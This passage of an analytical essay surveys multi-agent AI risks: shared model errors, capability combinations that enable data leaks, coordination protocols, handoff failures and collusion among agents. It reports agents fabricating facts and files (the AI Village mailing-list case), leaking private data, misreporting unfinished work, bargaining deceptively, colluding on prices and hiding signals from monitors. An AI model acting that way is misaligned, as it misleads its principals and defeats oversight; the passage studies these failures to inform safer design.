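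The 60% figure covers only cases where both models are wrong. It doesn't measure how often that happens, so it can't be used as a correlation in the payment formula. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong reviewers always give the same answer, even if their errors are independent. The figure matters when there are several possible answers, because matching wrong votes can win, while differing ones produce a split that may prompt someone to look more closely.

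Kim, Garg and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even after accounting for developer, architecture and size. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but share more of them. Shared mistakes affect oversight as well as voting. When one model graded a weaker one, it overstated the weaker model's accuracy, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. A supervising agent that runs on the same model as the agents it watches may therefore miss the errors it would make itself.

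Shared errors can also arise without anyone setting up a panel. The products in the AI Agent Index are built on so few model families that unrelated companies may be relying on the same models. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated the consequences for hiring. Up to 20 firms with the same job opening each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants independently at random.

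Some of that exclusion is probably deserved, since firms that judged applicants correctly would also reject the same people. But an applicant whom all the models wrongly reject is left with no other firm to try. Each firm could test its own tool, find an acceptable error rate, and still not see that other firms' tools wrongly reject the same people.

### Harm without a faulty agent

A system can become dangerous without any agent making a mistake or exceeding its limits. Suppose one of a company's agents can read customer records but can't send anything outside the company, while another can email anyone but can't read the records. Neither can leak a record alone, but together they can if the first agent can write to a folder that the second one reads.

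Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a formal version with three capabilities. Call them a (reading records), b (sending email) and f (leaking records, which is forbidden), and add one rule, that a and b together make f available. The closure of a set of capabilities, written cl, is everything an agent can reach from it by applying the rules until nothing new appears. Then

cl({a}) = {a}, cl({b}) = {b}, but cl({a, b}) = {a, b, f}

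Combining the two safe sets of capabilities has produced an unsafe one. A map that shows only what each capability leads to on its own can't represent this rule, which requires both a and b, without an artificial extra step for the pair. A safety check based on a map without that step would miss the leak.

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. His contribution is to apply the mathematics to AI agents. He also examined 900 recorded tasks from public benchmarks in which agents used several tools, and 42.6% contained a step that required more than one capability at once. Such combinations are therefore common, but the figure doesn't show how many of them are dangerous.

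Spera's proof concerns what the pair can do, not what it will do, so a pair of careful agents might never leak anything. But whether an agent is careless to copy customer records into a shared folder depends on who reads the folder and what they can do with the records. We could say that every leak involves an unsafe agent if we called an agent unsafe whenever it contributes to a harm. An agent's safety would then depend on the rest of the system, and nobody could establish it by testing the agent alone.

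*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) sorts the risks between interacting language models into three levels by the number of agents involved. The last column shows how the examples relate to the premises of the inference.

| Level | Agents involved | Examples | Premise that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | Two to five | One agent follows an instruction embedded in another's output | Agents behave as they did in the test |
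| Micro | Two to five | Combined outputs reveal data that each agent protects | Harm requires an unsafe agent |
| Meso | Dozens to hundreds | Similar models reach a false consensus | Errors are independent |
| Macro | The whole system | Each agent does well on its own measure while the overall result gets worse | Harm requires an unsafe agent |

Bisconti and colleagues suggest that three conditions make systemic risks more likely: how the agents are connected, how hard their reasoning is to follow, and how far their goals have drifted apart. At some point, which they call the "Emergent Systemic Risk Horizon", the group becomes unstable even though every model in it is aligned. They also propose measurements, such as the time an error takes to reach half the agents.

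The taxonomy provides useful vocabulary, but it is conceptual and the researchers haven't yet tested it. Nobody knows where the horizon lies in a real system, or whether there is a sharp boundary. The list also mixes in some faults of individual models, such as sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The taxonomy defines a systemic risk as one that single-model evaluations can't observe, but this is too strict, since a tester could find the bias in the naming game by giving one agent invented memories.

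### General capability spread across a network

If two agents can together do something forbidden that neither can do alone, a large network might acquire abilities that none of its members has. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, considers the extreme case, in which a network of agents amounts to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper defines AGI as an AI system that can perform any task that people routinely perform. Most safety work assumes that AGI will first appear as a single system built by one developer. The paper suggests it might instead first appear as a "patchwork" of less capable agents that pass tasks to whichever of them has the right skill or tool.

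In one example, four agents produce a financial report. One divides up the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth writes code to analyse trends. A single agent with all the necessary tools could probably do this today, so the example illustrates dividing up access more than dividing up skill. But the same process could work for harder tasks. Specialised agents are often cheaper than the most capable model, and standard protocols make it easier for agents to find and use one another.

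A safety threshold for individual models could miss a dangerous network of agents. A developer might tighten its safeguards when a model can carry out every stage of a complex cyberattack by itself. Five agents that can each manage only one or two stages would all fall below that threshold, even if together they covered every stage. The developer can reduce this risk by testing its model with tools and other agents, but it can't test every combination that outsiders will assemble from several developers' agents.

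It may also be unclear when to run the test. A single model has a release date, but a network can improve gradually as agents join it, or suddenly when someone introduces a better way to distribute tasks. Agents might even gain missing skills by hiring human experts for narrow jobs while keeping control of the overall goal. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring whether groups of agents routinely solve tasks that no member can solve alone, and whether stable clusters with heavy communication are forming. This monitoring is part of a wider proposal with four layers of safeguards.

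One premise of the hypothesis, that single agents are limited, has quickly become dated. Tomašev and colleagues supported it by pointing out that most models could complete only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures this length as a "time horizon". *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the longest horizon in January 2026 at about five hours, at a success rate of around 50%. The next version of the same model reached about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). By then, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length was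 doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

The evidence better supports the premise that models' skills are uneven. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in the same update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

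These results make it less likely that a patchwork will be the first form of AGI. When one agent can do a week's work, there is less reason to assemble a team of weaker ones, and a single model may reach AGI first. A patchwork also needs members with complementary skills. If all the leading models have weak judgement, connecting more of them won't fix that unless the network includes people. But thresholds for individual agents are weak whichever route comes first, because testing the members understates the abilities of any group that can do more than its best member.

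### How much single agents still matter

The quality of individual agents still matters. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of model, task and structure, including single agents and four kinds of team, while keeping the tools, prompts and computing budget the same. Average performance rose with the capability of the underlying model in every structure. But once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of a task's cases, adding agents tended to make the results worse.

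The teams' structure also affected their results. Teams whose members worked independently amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for teams with a central coordinator that checked the work before combining it. Compared with a single agent, performance ranged from an 81% improvement on financial analysis to a 70% decline on planning tasks in which each step constrains the next. The study measures success at tasks, not safety, and its statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in results. Still, it suggests that a designer can prevent many failures by improving the agents and adding a check in the right place.

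*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) makes an even stronger case for attention to individual agents. It reports successful attacks on real coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in which one agent passed another a falsehood, which then spread through their shared context. It concludes that a system's safety largely tracks that of its least safe model. If this held exactly, testers could infer a system's safety by testing every agent and taking the worst result.

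A system isn't always exactly as safe as its weakest member, though. The two agents that can leak customer records together are less safe as a pair than either is alone, and a coordinator that checks the others' work can make a system safer than its weakest member. The same work also warns that each handoff can remove evidence a later agent would need to check a claim, a risk that comes from the connections between agents.

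Bajaj and colleagues go too far when they argue that safety depends on the structure of interactions and not on the scale or alignment of the models. Their parallel system failed with a small model and worked reasonably well with a larger one. Tests of individual agents are necessary and often the best place to start, but they support a claim about the whole system only when combined with facts about how the agents are connected. A tester also needs to know what each agent will read from the others, how often the agents go wrong on the same cases, and what their permissions allow them to do together.

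A company can, at least in principle, find out which models its own agents run on. A marketplace operator would need sellers to disclose this before it could estimate how many agents might fail at once. On the open web, nobody has the authority to demand that information, so an agent that asks five unfamiliar agents for a second opinion may get all five answers from the same model.

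## Coordination among agents that share a goal

Agents that share a goal can still fail as a group, even if they run on different models and seldom make mistakes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) classifies the failures of multi-agent systems by the agents' incentives. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to work together, and conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to work together. Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, for example between sellers who ought to compete.

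Agents share a goal if they prefer the same outcomes. Two agents that want the same prize share a goal only if they win or lose it together. A company can arrange this more easily with software than with people, because it can give all its agents the same objective. Agents from different companies can nearly share a goal, as when a buyer's agent and a carrier's agent both want a shipment to arrive on time.

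Agents that share a goal can still fail to coordinate if they follow different conventions. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated cars that had to make way for emergency vehicles. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on the American convention of pulling over to the right and another on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Either convention works if everyone follows it, but the trained copies failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The researchers built in the mismatch and gave the cars no chance to agree on a side beforehand, so the experiment shows that such failures can happen but not how common they are.

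If the cars could exchange messages, one could announce its side and the other would have no reason to ignore it. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating, though they don't expect the same of conflict or collusion. But the agents still have to know what they need to agree on and mean the same thing by their words.

### One delivery under two protocols

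Two open protocols standardise much of this communication. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent delegate work to another. Ghumare (2026) describes the stages of an A2A task in *A2A v1.0*. Suppose the company's purchasing agent has bought its servers and needs a carrier to deliver them, and the carrier has its own booking agent.

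1. The purchasing agent fetches the booking agent's "agent card", a file at a fixed location on the carrier's website. The card lists the agent's skills, the addresses where other agents can reach it and the way to log in.
2. The addresses appear in order of preference. The purchasing agent's software takes the first one whose technical format it supports.
3. The purchasing agent sends a message, which can contain text, files, links or structured data. This one gives the number of servers, the pick-up point, the destination and a deadline of 14 March.
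4. The booking agent opens a task with its own identifier and marks it as submitted, then as working.
5. To find a free lorry, the booking agent uses MCP to call the carrier's scheduling tool. The request names the tool and gives it the date and route.
6. If the booking agent needs the opening hours of the loading dock, it marks the task "input required". The purchasing agent replies under the same identifier.
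7. The booking agent attaches the booking confirmation, which A2A calls an artifact, and marks the task completed. A task can also end as failed, cancelled or rejected.

The purchasing agent can follow progress by polling at intervals, keeping a connection open or registering an address for updates. It does not see the tool call in step 5, because A2A treats the other agent as opaque and gives the client no information about its model, memory or plan.

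With its July release, Model Context Protocol (2026) published a short example of a tool call, in which a program uses a tool called "search" to look for "otters". Each request now carries the protocol version and the caller's identity, so any copy of the server can answer it without a record of earlier requests.

Each protocol began at a single company, but both now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) reports that Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and contributed it to the foundation in December 2025. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and soon gave it to the Linux Foundation. A2A's first stable version came out in March 2026, and the protocol joined MCP at the new foundation on 17 August.

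The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support A2A. Huawei has made it the standard link between its phone assistant, Celia, and the agents inside apps, and Tencent's WeChat is adopting it so that assistants can start messages and calls. These are among the clearer examples of one company's agent giving work to another's, though the foundation reporting them also hosts the standard.

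The protocols leave the meaning of a message to the agents. Unless the two companies have agreed whether "deadline" means dispatch or arrival, the servers can arrive late even though every message was valid and the task was marked "completed". Even if both agents mean arrival, they may differ over whether a delivery at 11 p.m. counts as on time or whether a day's delay is acceptable at a lower price.

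An agent card can also be wrong. Version 1.0 of A2A supports signed cards, but a signature only proves who issued the card. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) observed an agent that reported having no web access because its browser tool was off, although it could fetch pages through the command line. They also replaced A2A with a simpler relay and found no systematic change in results. Common protocols save companies from building a custom connection for every pair of agents, but there is little reason to expect the choice of protocol alone to improve coordination.

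### How often coordination fails

The most widely cited measurement is in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025), which identifies 14 failure modes in 1,642 records of seven multi-agent frameworks working on benchmark tasks. Human annotators agreed closely on the labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Six of the modes concern misalignment between agents, such as withholding information, failing to ask for clarification or drifting off the task, and together they make up about 32% of the failures. The other modes are faults in the system's design or in how its output is checked.

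"About a third" is a rough figure. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the study put it at 37%. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per failure because the causes often interact, so any single cause's share depends partly on how the labels are counted.

The share also depends on how miscoordination is defined. One of the six modes, a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action, can happen to an agent working alone. But the agents in these frameworks all work for the same user, so by Hammond and colleagues' definition, unclear roles and a missing final check would often count as miscoordination too, and the share would be well above a third.

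The figure also describes older models on benchmarks. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures that developers reported on the code-sharing site GitHub, and 63% of them belonged to types that match none of the 14 modes. In a closer look at 50 random cases, the share was 78%, though the two methods disagreed on 14 of them. Coordination may therefore account for a smaller share of failures in working software than in benchmark runs. But some failures are never reported. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) documents faults in a live agent system that people discovered hours to months later, while every automatic detector indicated normal operation.

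Shekkizhar and colleagues provide the best evidence on newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. They recorded more than 2,500 runs in 488 scenarios, 374 of them cooperative, and gave each agent its own sealed workspace and private documents. They found 20 failure modes, many of which resemble the older ones. They don't estimate how often each occurs, so there is still no equivalent of the one-third figure for newer models.

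### Misread handoffs

Misreadings typically start when the receiving agent guesses at information missing from a message. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks the company's chatbot for a flight to Sydney for a conference and two nights in a hotel. The chatbot passes an accurate plain-text summary to a booking agent. The booking agent assumes that the traveller, like most, is an executive leaving from head office, and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport.

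A structured handoff replaces the summary with a form that includes fields for the departure airport and cabin class. If they are empty, the booking agent sends the form back and the chatbot asks the contractor. Reid and colleagues rate this among the most valuable safeguards for agents inside one organisation. They cite GitHub's engineers, who blamed unreliable handoffs on "missing structure, not model capability".

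The form has drawbacks. Somebody has to decide in advance what belongs on it, so it may have no field for a contractor's request for a wheelchair-accessible room. A free-text field for remarks would solve this but bring back some of the ambiguity. The software can check that the departure airport exists, but it can't check whether the chatbot asked the contractor or guessed. When the agents belong to different companies, the companies have to agree on every field and what it means.

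Cemri and colleagues are less optimistic and don't expect message formats alone to cure misalignment. *ToMAS* (2026) likewise notes that agents often fail to combine what they know even when they receive each other's messages. I think these positions are compatible, because a message format is good at exposing missing information but poor at exposing wrong information or bad reasoning.

 

A form also can't help if no handoff takes place. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' legal scenarios, a lead agent had a directory of specialist agents, but whether it contacted them depended mostly on whether the task named the documents they held. One report listed an expert's statement and a data file as "not provided", although both were with agents the lead had never contacted. Naming each document's holder in the task would fix this, but only if somebody already knows which agent has which document.

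Agents that share a goal can fail together even when each is right about what it can see. Suppose two agents each approve a 6,000-dollar purchase after correctly checking that the budget has 10,000 dollars left. The company overspends because neither agent keeps track of pending approvals. *Global Coherence* (2026) gives an exact mathematical condition for this kind of failure. In its experiments, running the models differently didn't remove the failures, but making something responsible for the missing information did. More capable agents might notice the gap more often, but a surer remedy is a single record of commitments that both agents must update before they buy.

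### Errors along a chain

Even rare errors add up when work passes through many hands. Suppose a task has ten steps, each step goes right 95% of the time, and any error spoils the result. If the errors are independent, the whole task succeeds with a probability of

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Now add a check at each handoff that catches half the errors. If an agent or a person corrects every error the check catches, the chance of passing on an error falls from 5% to 2.5% per step, and the task succeeds with a probability of

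0.975¹⁰ ≈ 0.78

If the check only stops the run, no more tasks succeed, but fewer wrong results get through. About 78% of runs finish without an alarm. Since 60% of all runs are correct, about 18% finish with an undetected error.

| Design | Correct result | Unnoticed wrong result | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| A check at each handoff, with errors corrected | 78% | 22% | 0% |
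| A check at each handoff that stops the run | 60% | 18% | 22% |
| One check at the end that stops the run | 60% | 20% | 20% |

A single check at the end does almost as well as ten checks that only stop the run, if it also catches half of the faulty results. Reid and colleagues recommend comparing the final output with the user's original request, because the group may have strayed from the task even if each agent did its own part correctly. Cemri and colleagues added a check of this kind and improved task success by 15.6%. But with only a final check, an error in the first step wastes the nine steps that follow, and the check may not show where the error arose.

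Checks also raise false alarms. If each of the ten checks wrongly rejects 2% of good work, about 18% of flawless runs will stop at least once. These interruptions are easier to justify for a payment run than for a restaurant booking.

Real errors are rarely independent. If all ten steps failed on the same difficult tasks, the chain would succeed 95% of the time, so shared errors do less damage in a chain than in a panel of reviewers. But an early mistake can mislead every later agent. Reid and colleagues cite Barrak's study of a system with a planner, an executor and a critic. In that system, a flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure, and later agents corrected few of the errors they received. A company that can run only one check partway through should probably put it right after the plan.

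Another option is to have fewer steps. Cutting the chain from ten steps to five raises its success rate to 77%, which helps nearly as much as correcting half the errors at every handoff. Reid and colleagues advise companies to consider whether a task needs an autonomous agent at all. To process invoices, for example, a language model could extract the amounts, ordinary code could compare them with the orders, and a person could deal with any mismatch. Because this workflow is fixed, it doesn't require agents to negotiate or work out what another agent meant.

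A task that needs an agent may still not need a team. *ToMAS* reviews earlier comparisons and concludes that the simpler design generally performs better at the same cost. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a similar result for single agents that had the same tools and information as a team. A fixed workflow is less flexible, however, since it can't handle an invoice that combines three orders unless somebody has planned for that. A single agent also can't replace a team whose members hold documents they aren't allowed to share.

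### Conformity

Designers often have agents discuss a question so that they can correct one another, but discussion can also spread a mistake. Developers train language models to be agreeable to users, and in a group the same tendency pulls agents towards the majority view. In experiments cited by Reid and colleagues, Weng and colleagues found substantial conformity in a range of leading models. According to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, the pressure to agree in a debate can suppress a correct minority view.

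Agents also tend to accept one another's factual claims. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' runs, an agent wrongly reported that it had no access to a source, and the rest of the group accepted this and stopped trying. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but in more than 2,500 runs the researchers found none that went back to a source to test another agent's claim unless the process required it. This is a strong argument for building checks into the process instead of relying on agents to check claims unprompted.

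One remedy for conformity is to collect each agent's answer before it sees the others'. This requires few resources, but an agent with a crucial fact can't share it before the vote. Designers can also assign an agent to argue against the majority, limit how much of the earlier discussion agents see, or vary who speaks first. A designated dissenter may talk the group out of a correct answer, so its value depends on how often the majority is wrong.

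### The contact list that never existed

A false belief can outlast the conversation that produced it, especially if it ends up in a shared file. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes the best-documented case, which comes from the AI Village, a public experiment that AI Digest runs. In the experiment, AI agents from several companies each have a computer, an email account and a memory, and share a group chat that visitors can join.

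On 15 May 2025 the agents received the goal of writing a story and celebrating it with 100 people in person. Four of them worked on the event: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. They ran mostly without supervision for two hours a day. o3 was supposed to find a venue but invented a budget and a phone, and the others based their plans on them. Claude Sonnet negotiated with one venue before learning that it cost $7,500.

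Then o3 referred to a mailing list of 93 people, which didn't exist, and told Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file named "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the title of the story, instead of reporting that there was no such list. The other agents could now find a file with the right name, and they treated it as evidence that the list was real.

All four agents spent four days trying to recover the contact list, even though several people repeatedly told them it had never existed. Claude Opus tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and produced a list of the agents themselves and the project's help desk. Sonnet did much the same and added three venues, and o3 later added some local media outlets.

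Accounts of the ending differ. Reid and colleagues write that a human stepped in after each agent had lost more than eight hours, while AI Digest writes that the agents gave up and recognised that the list had never existed. The event went ahead on 18 June in a San Francisco park, with 23 people.

The case is a single anecdote about models from 2025, but it shows how the failure worked. o3's claim was an ordinary fabrication by one agent. It became a problem for the group because, as AI Digest observes, the other agents tended to take claims at face value and write them into their memories. People posted corrections in a chat where other visitors were distracting the agents, for instance by encouraging them to look at cat pictures. Meanwhile the group ignored artwork that Gemini really had made, so whether a claim lasted in the agents' collective memory evidently had little to do with whether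 it was true.

Using models from three companies didn't prevent any of this. Diverse models may be less likely to invent the same list, but they can still accept a list that another model invented. The operator removed o3 for spreading false information. According to AI Digest's profile of the agent, o3 left on 30 November, more than five months after the event.

An origin label on the file would have addressed the problem more directly. Software could record that Claude Sonnet had created the file, when, and that it was empty. This takes little effort, but it helps only if the agents read the label and take it into account. A label that also names the evidence for a file's contents is more useful but harder to get right, since Sonnet might have entered "list supplied by o3". Reid and colleagues also suggest checking shared facts against an outside source from time to time. Here, that would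 have meant asking for one name and address from the list before anyone spent a second day on it.

### Sharing context and protecting it

Most of these remedies give agents more information about one another's work. But an agent that serves several people may then reveal one person's information to another, even when they share a goal and nobody attacks the system. For example, an assistant that arranges meetings for a department might tell one employee that a meeting has to start after 2 p.m. because another has a hospital appointment.

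Reid and colleagues call this context leakage and attribute it partly to developers training language models mostly to talk to one user at a time. They cite tests by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which models summarising meetings leaked private information roughly 40% of the time, despite explicit instructions to protect it. They also cite evidence that models get worse at withholding information as a conversation grows longer, so short tests probably understate the risk. Shekkizhar and colleagues don't give a comparable rate for newer models, but they found that leaks were still the default. Agents pasted whole files into messages, including private contact keys, when the recipient needed only one fact.

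The most direct protection is for the assistant to handle each employee's request in a separate context, with no access to the others. It then can't reveal one employee's information to another, but it also can't find a time that suits everyone. The more strictly a designer separates the agents' information, the more the agents depend on handoffs and the more often they have to guess at what they can't see.

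A good compromise is for agents to share conclusions instead of the material behind them. An employee's calendar agent can pass on "free after 2 p.m." without the reason. When data has to pass through the system, agents can work with placeholders such as "customer 7's address". A separate program fills in the real address only after checking that the recipient is allowed to have it. Both methods require somebody to decide beforehand who needs what, so they work poorly for open-ended tasks, where a detail that seemed irrelevant can turn out to matter.

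Sharing only conclusions also makes errors harder to catch. A colleague's agent that receives "free after 2 p.m." can't check it without seeing the calendar, and a law firm's agent can't show another firm the privileged document behind its advice. Within one organisation, the employer can let a trusted checker see both sides. Separate companies would first have to agree on a checker and on what it may disclose, and without one the recipient has to trust the other agent. Shekkizhar and colleagues point out that an outside observer who sees only "not provided" needs logs of what information each agent had to tell an honest mistake from deliberate concealment.

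## Coordination among agents with different interests

Agents that work for the same principal may withhold information by mistake, but agents that work for different principals can have good reason to do it on purpose. For example, a supplier's sales agent may hide its minimum price from the buyer's agent. Governance should usually help such agents cooperate, because a sale can leave both companies better off. But if two suppliers' agents learn to cooperate, their customers may pay more.

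### Traders and cartels use the same tools

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compares several ways of getting self-interested agents to cooperate. One of its four games is the prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player scores higher by defecting whatever the other does, so two rational players get 1 point each when they could have had 2.

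The researchers told six language models to maximise their own points. Without help, all except the older GPT-4o almost always defected. The table shows the average share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved, from 0% if everyone defects to 100% if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | How it works | Gain achieved |
|---|---|---|
| None | Players choose once | 7% |
| Reputation | Players change partners and see each partner's record | 23–32% |
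| Repetition | The same players meet again and again | 59% |
| Mediation | Players can let a third party choose for them | 70% |
| Contracts | Players agree on payments that depend on what each does | 80% |

Suppose the players sign a contract under which anyone who defects must give the other 2 points. A lone defector now keeps only 3 − 2 = 1, so it does better by cooperating. Two competing sellers are in much the same position. Suppose each earns 10 per period if both charge a high price and 4 if they compete, while a seller that undercuts the other earns 18. A contract that makes the undercutter pay its rival 9 keeps both prices high, because 18 − 9 is less than 10. This contract works the same way as the first, but it harms customers, who pay the higher prices.

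Sellers may not need a contract to commit to a pricing strategy. In the model from *Pricing with algorithms* (2022), a seller that hands its pricing to an algorithm is committed to that algorithm's strategy until the next update. This commitment is enough for at least one seller to earn close to a monopoly profit in every equilibrium.

Hammond and colleagues define collusion as unwanted cooperation, but this definition does not specify who must object to the cooperation. A more usable test compares the outcome with what would have happened if each agent had acted without counting on the others' response. Coordination is collusion if the participants gain from the difference and the gain comes from breaking a rule or from depriving other people of something the setting exists to give them. A market is meant to provide competition between sellers, and a panel of reviewers is meant to provide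 independent judgement, so a checking agent that overlooks another agent's mistakes in return for the same favour is also colluding.

Fishing limits are a harder case. Fishers who agree to catch less resemble a cartel, since both restrict supply. But without any limit the fish may run out, leaving buyers with nothing. A limit therefore passes the test if it keeps the stock healthy, but not if it is tighter than that and only raises the price of fish. To apply the test, somebody has to know roughly how many fish can be caught without depleting the lake.

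### Deceptive bargaining

A buyer's agent can keep its spending limit secret without being deceptive. Its bargaining becomes deceptive if it wins better terms through false claims or broken promises that its principal wouldn't consider fair or that the shared rules forbid. Reid and colleagues give the examples of an agent that reports an unfinished job as finished and one that exaggerates how urgently it needs a shared resource. A more capable agent may also find and exploit a flaw in its counterparty, such as a tendency to accept the third offer.

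A principal may not know that its agent is bargaining in bad faith. A company can promise to deal fairly, but its agent decides what that means during a negotiation. Reid and colleagues cite simulations of trading and investment in which agents bargained in bad faith. These simulations show that such behaviour can happen, but not how common it is in real purchases.

One remedy is to let agents prove a claim without revealing all the information behind it. For example, a buyer's agent could show that it has enough money without disclosing the account balance. This works only for facts that somebody can certify, so a seller's agent could not use it to prove the lowest price the seller would accept.

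A neutral mediator might help agents with different interests reach a deal. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance* suggests that each side could confide its possible compromises to an AI system, which would erase them if no deal was possible. If a seller would take $8,000 and a buyer would pay $10,000, a mediator that splits the difference sets the price at $9,000. But if the seller claims that its minimum is $9,000, the price rises to $9,500, so each side still has a reason to lie, even if the mediator keeps its information secret. If both exaggerate too much, they lose a deal that would have suited them both.

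### Overuse of a shared resource

Agents can also harm one another without deception, by drawing on a resource they all need. In an example from Reid and colleagues, several agents share a daily allowance of calls to an online service. Each does its own task better by using the service freely, so together they use up the allowance early and all stall.

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim to study this problem. In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the agents catch 50 tons in total, the other 50 grow back to 100, and they can repeat this indefinitely. If they catch 60, the remaining 40 grow only to 80. Catching another 60 leaves 20, which grow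 to 40, too few for a third catch of 60.

Most of the 15 models tested emptied the lake, or its equivalent in two similar scenarios, within a few months. The best, GPT-4o, lasted the full 12 months in 8 of 15 runs. This fell to 5 of 15 when a newcomer that cared only about its own profit joined an established group. Communication reduced overuse by 21%.

Reid and colleagues present these results as a tragedy of the commons, in which individually sensible choices ruin a shared resource. Piatti and colleagues instead attribute most of the failures to the models not working out the long-term effects of their catches. Asking the agents to consider what would happen if everyone did the same helped considerably. Failures of this kind should become rarer as models improve, but real conflicts of interest won't.

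Later studies let the agents organise themselves. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), candidates proposed a fishing policy each round and the other agents voted. Elected leadership raised the group's welfare by 55.4% and its survival time by 128.6%, even though each agent still chose its own catch.

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let agents write binding laws as short computer programs and tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. When fish were plentiful, the share of groups that survived without anyone starving rose from 52.5% (21 of 40 runs) to 75.0% (30 of 40). This result is encouraging but not firm, because the difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

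When the lake couldn't feed all five agents, laws made almost no difference, and only one group in 40 survived without starvation. The agents drafted laws that would have removed a member but usually voted them down. In a replay with a fixed law, the agents approved the removal 8% of the time when the preview named the agent to be removed, and 55% of the time when the removal took effect only in a later round. A stock of 100 units in a common treasury raised survival to 27.5%, mostly by making removals unnecessary. So it seems better to build up a reserve while resources are plentiful than to rely on agents to share out losses during a shortage.

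These agents also started with equal rights to the fish. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that nobody in GovSim has the power to seize what is left in the pool. A platform's owner might well have that power.

### Quotas, prices and Ostrom's conditions

Communities have managed fisheries, forests and irrigation canals for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom identified eight conditions that lasting arrangements tended to share. It is clear who may use the resource, and the rules suit local circumstances. The users help to change the rules, and monitors answer to the users. Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences, and there is a cheap way to settle disputes. Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise, and large systems consist of smaller, nested ones.

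Some of these conditions are easier to meet for shared software services than for fisheries, because a platform can count every call to a service and enforce a limit automatically. Others are harder to meet. If an agent can return under a new name, it is unclear who the users are, and a small penalty works only if the principal feels it and changes the agent's instructions. Voluntary restraint is a poor substitute for enforcement, because a company that tells its agents to hold back leaves more for its competitors.

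The simplest rule is a quota. Suppose ten agents share 1,000 calls a day and each gets 100. On a day when one agent needs 300 and the others need 50 each, 450 calls go unused while the busy agent stops at 100. A price for each call would fix this, since agents with little to do would leave the calls to the busy one. But a price also favours the principal with the most money, whose task may not be the most urgent. A sensible combination is to give each agent a basic quota and let it sell what it doesn't need.

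### Open, tacit and hidden collusion

Unlike depleting a shared resource, collusion usually benefits the companies that run the agents. These companies have little reason to look for it, so the marketplace or a regulator has to.

Collusion is easiest to find if the agents discuss it openly, because somebody can read their messages. In tacit collusion, each agent watches the others' prices and learns that undercutting them starts a price war. In hidden (steganographic) collusion, agents pass signals in something that looks innocent, such as their choice of words or the timing of their bids. This last form has the least evidence. Reid and colleagues cite experiments in which pairs of GPT-4o agents developed the kind of signalling that hidden collusion would need, but this falls well short of a secret cartel. They also warn against training agents to avoid whatever a monitor flags, since this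 may teach them to hide their coordination.

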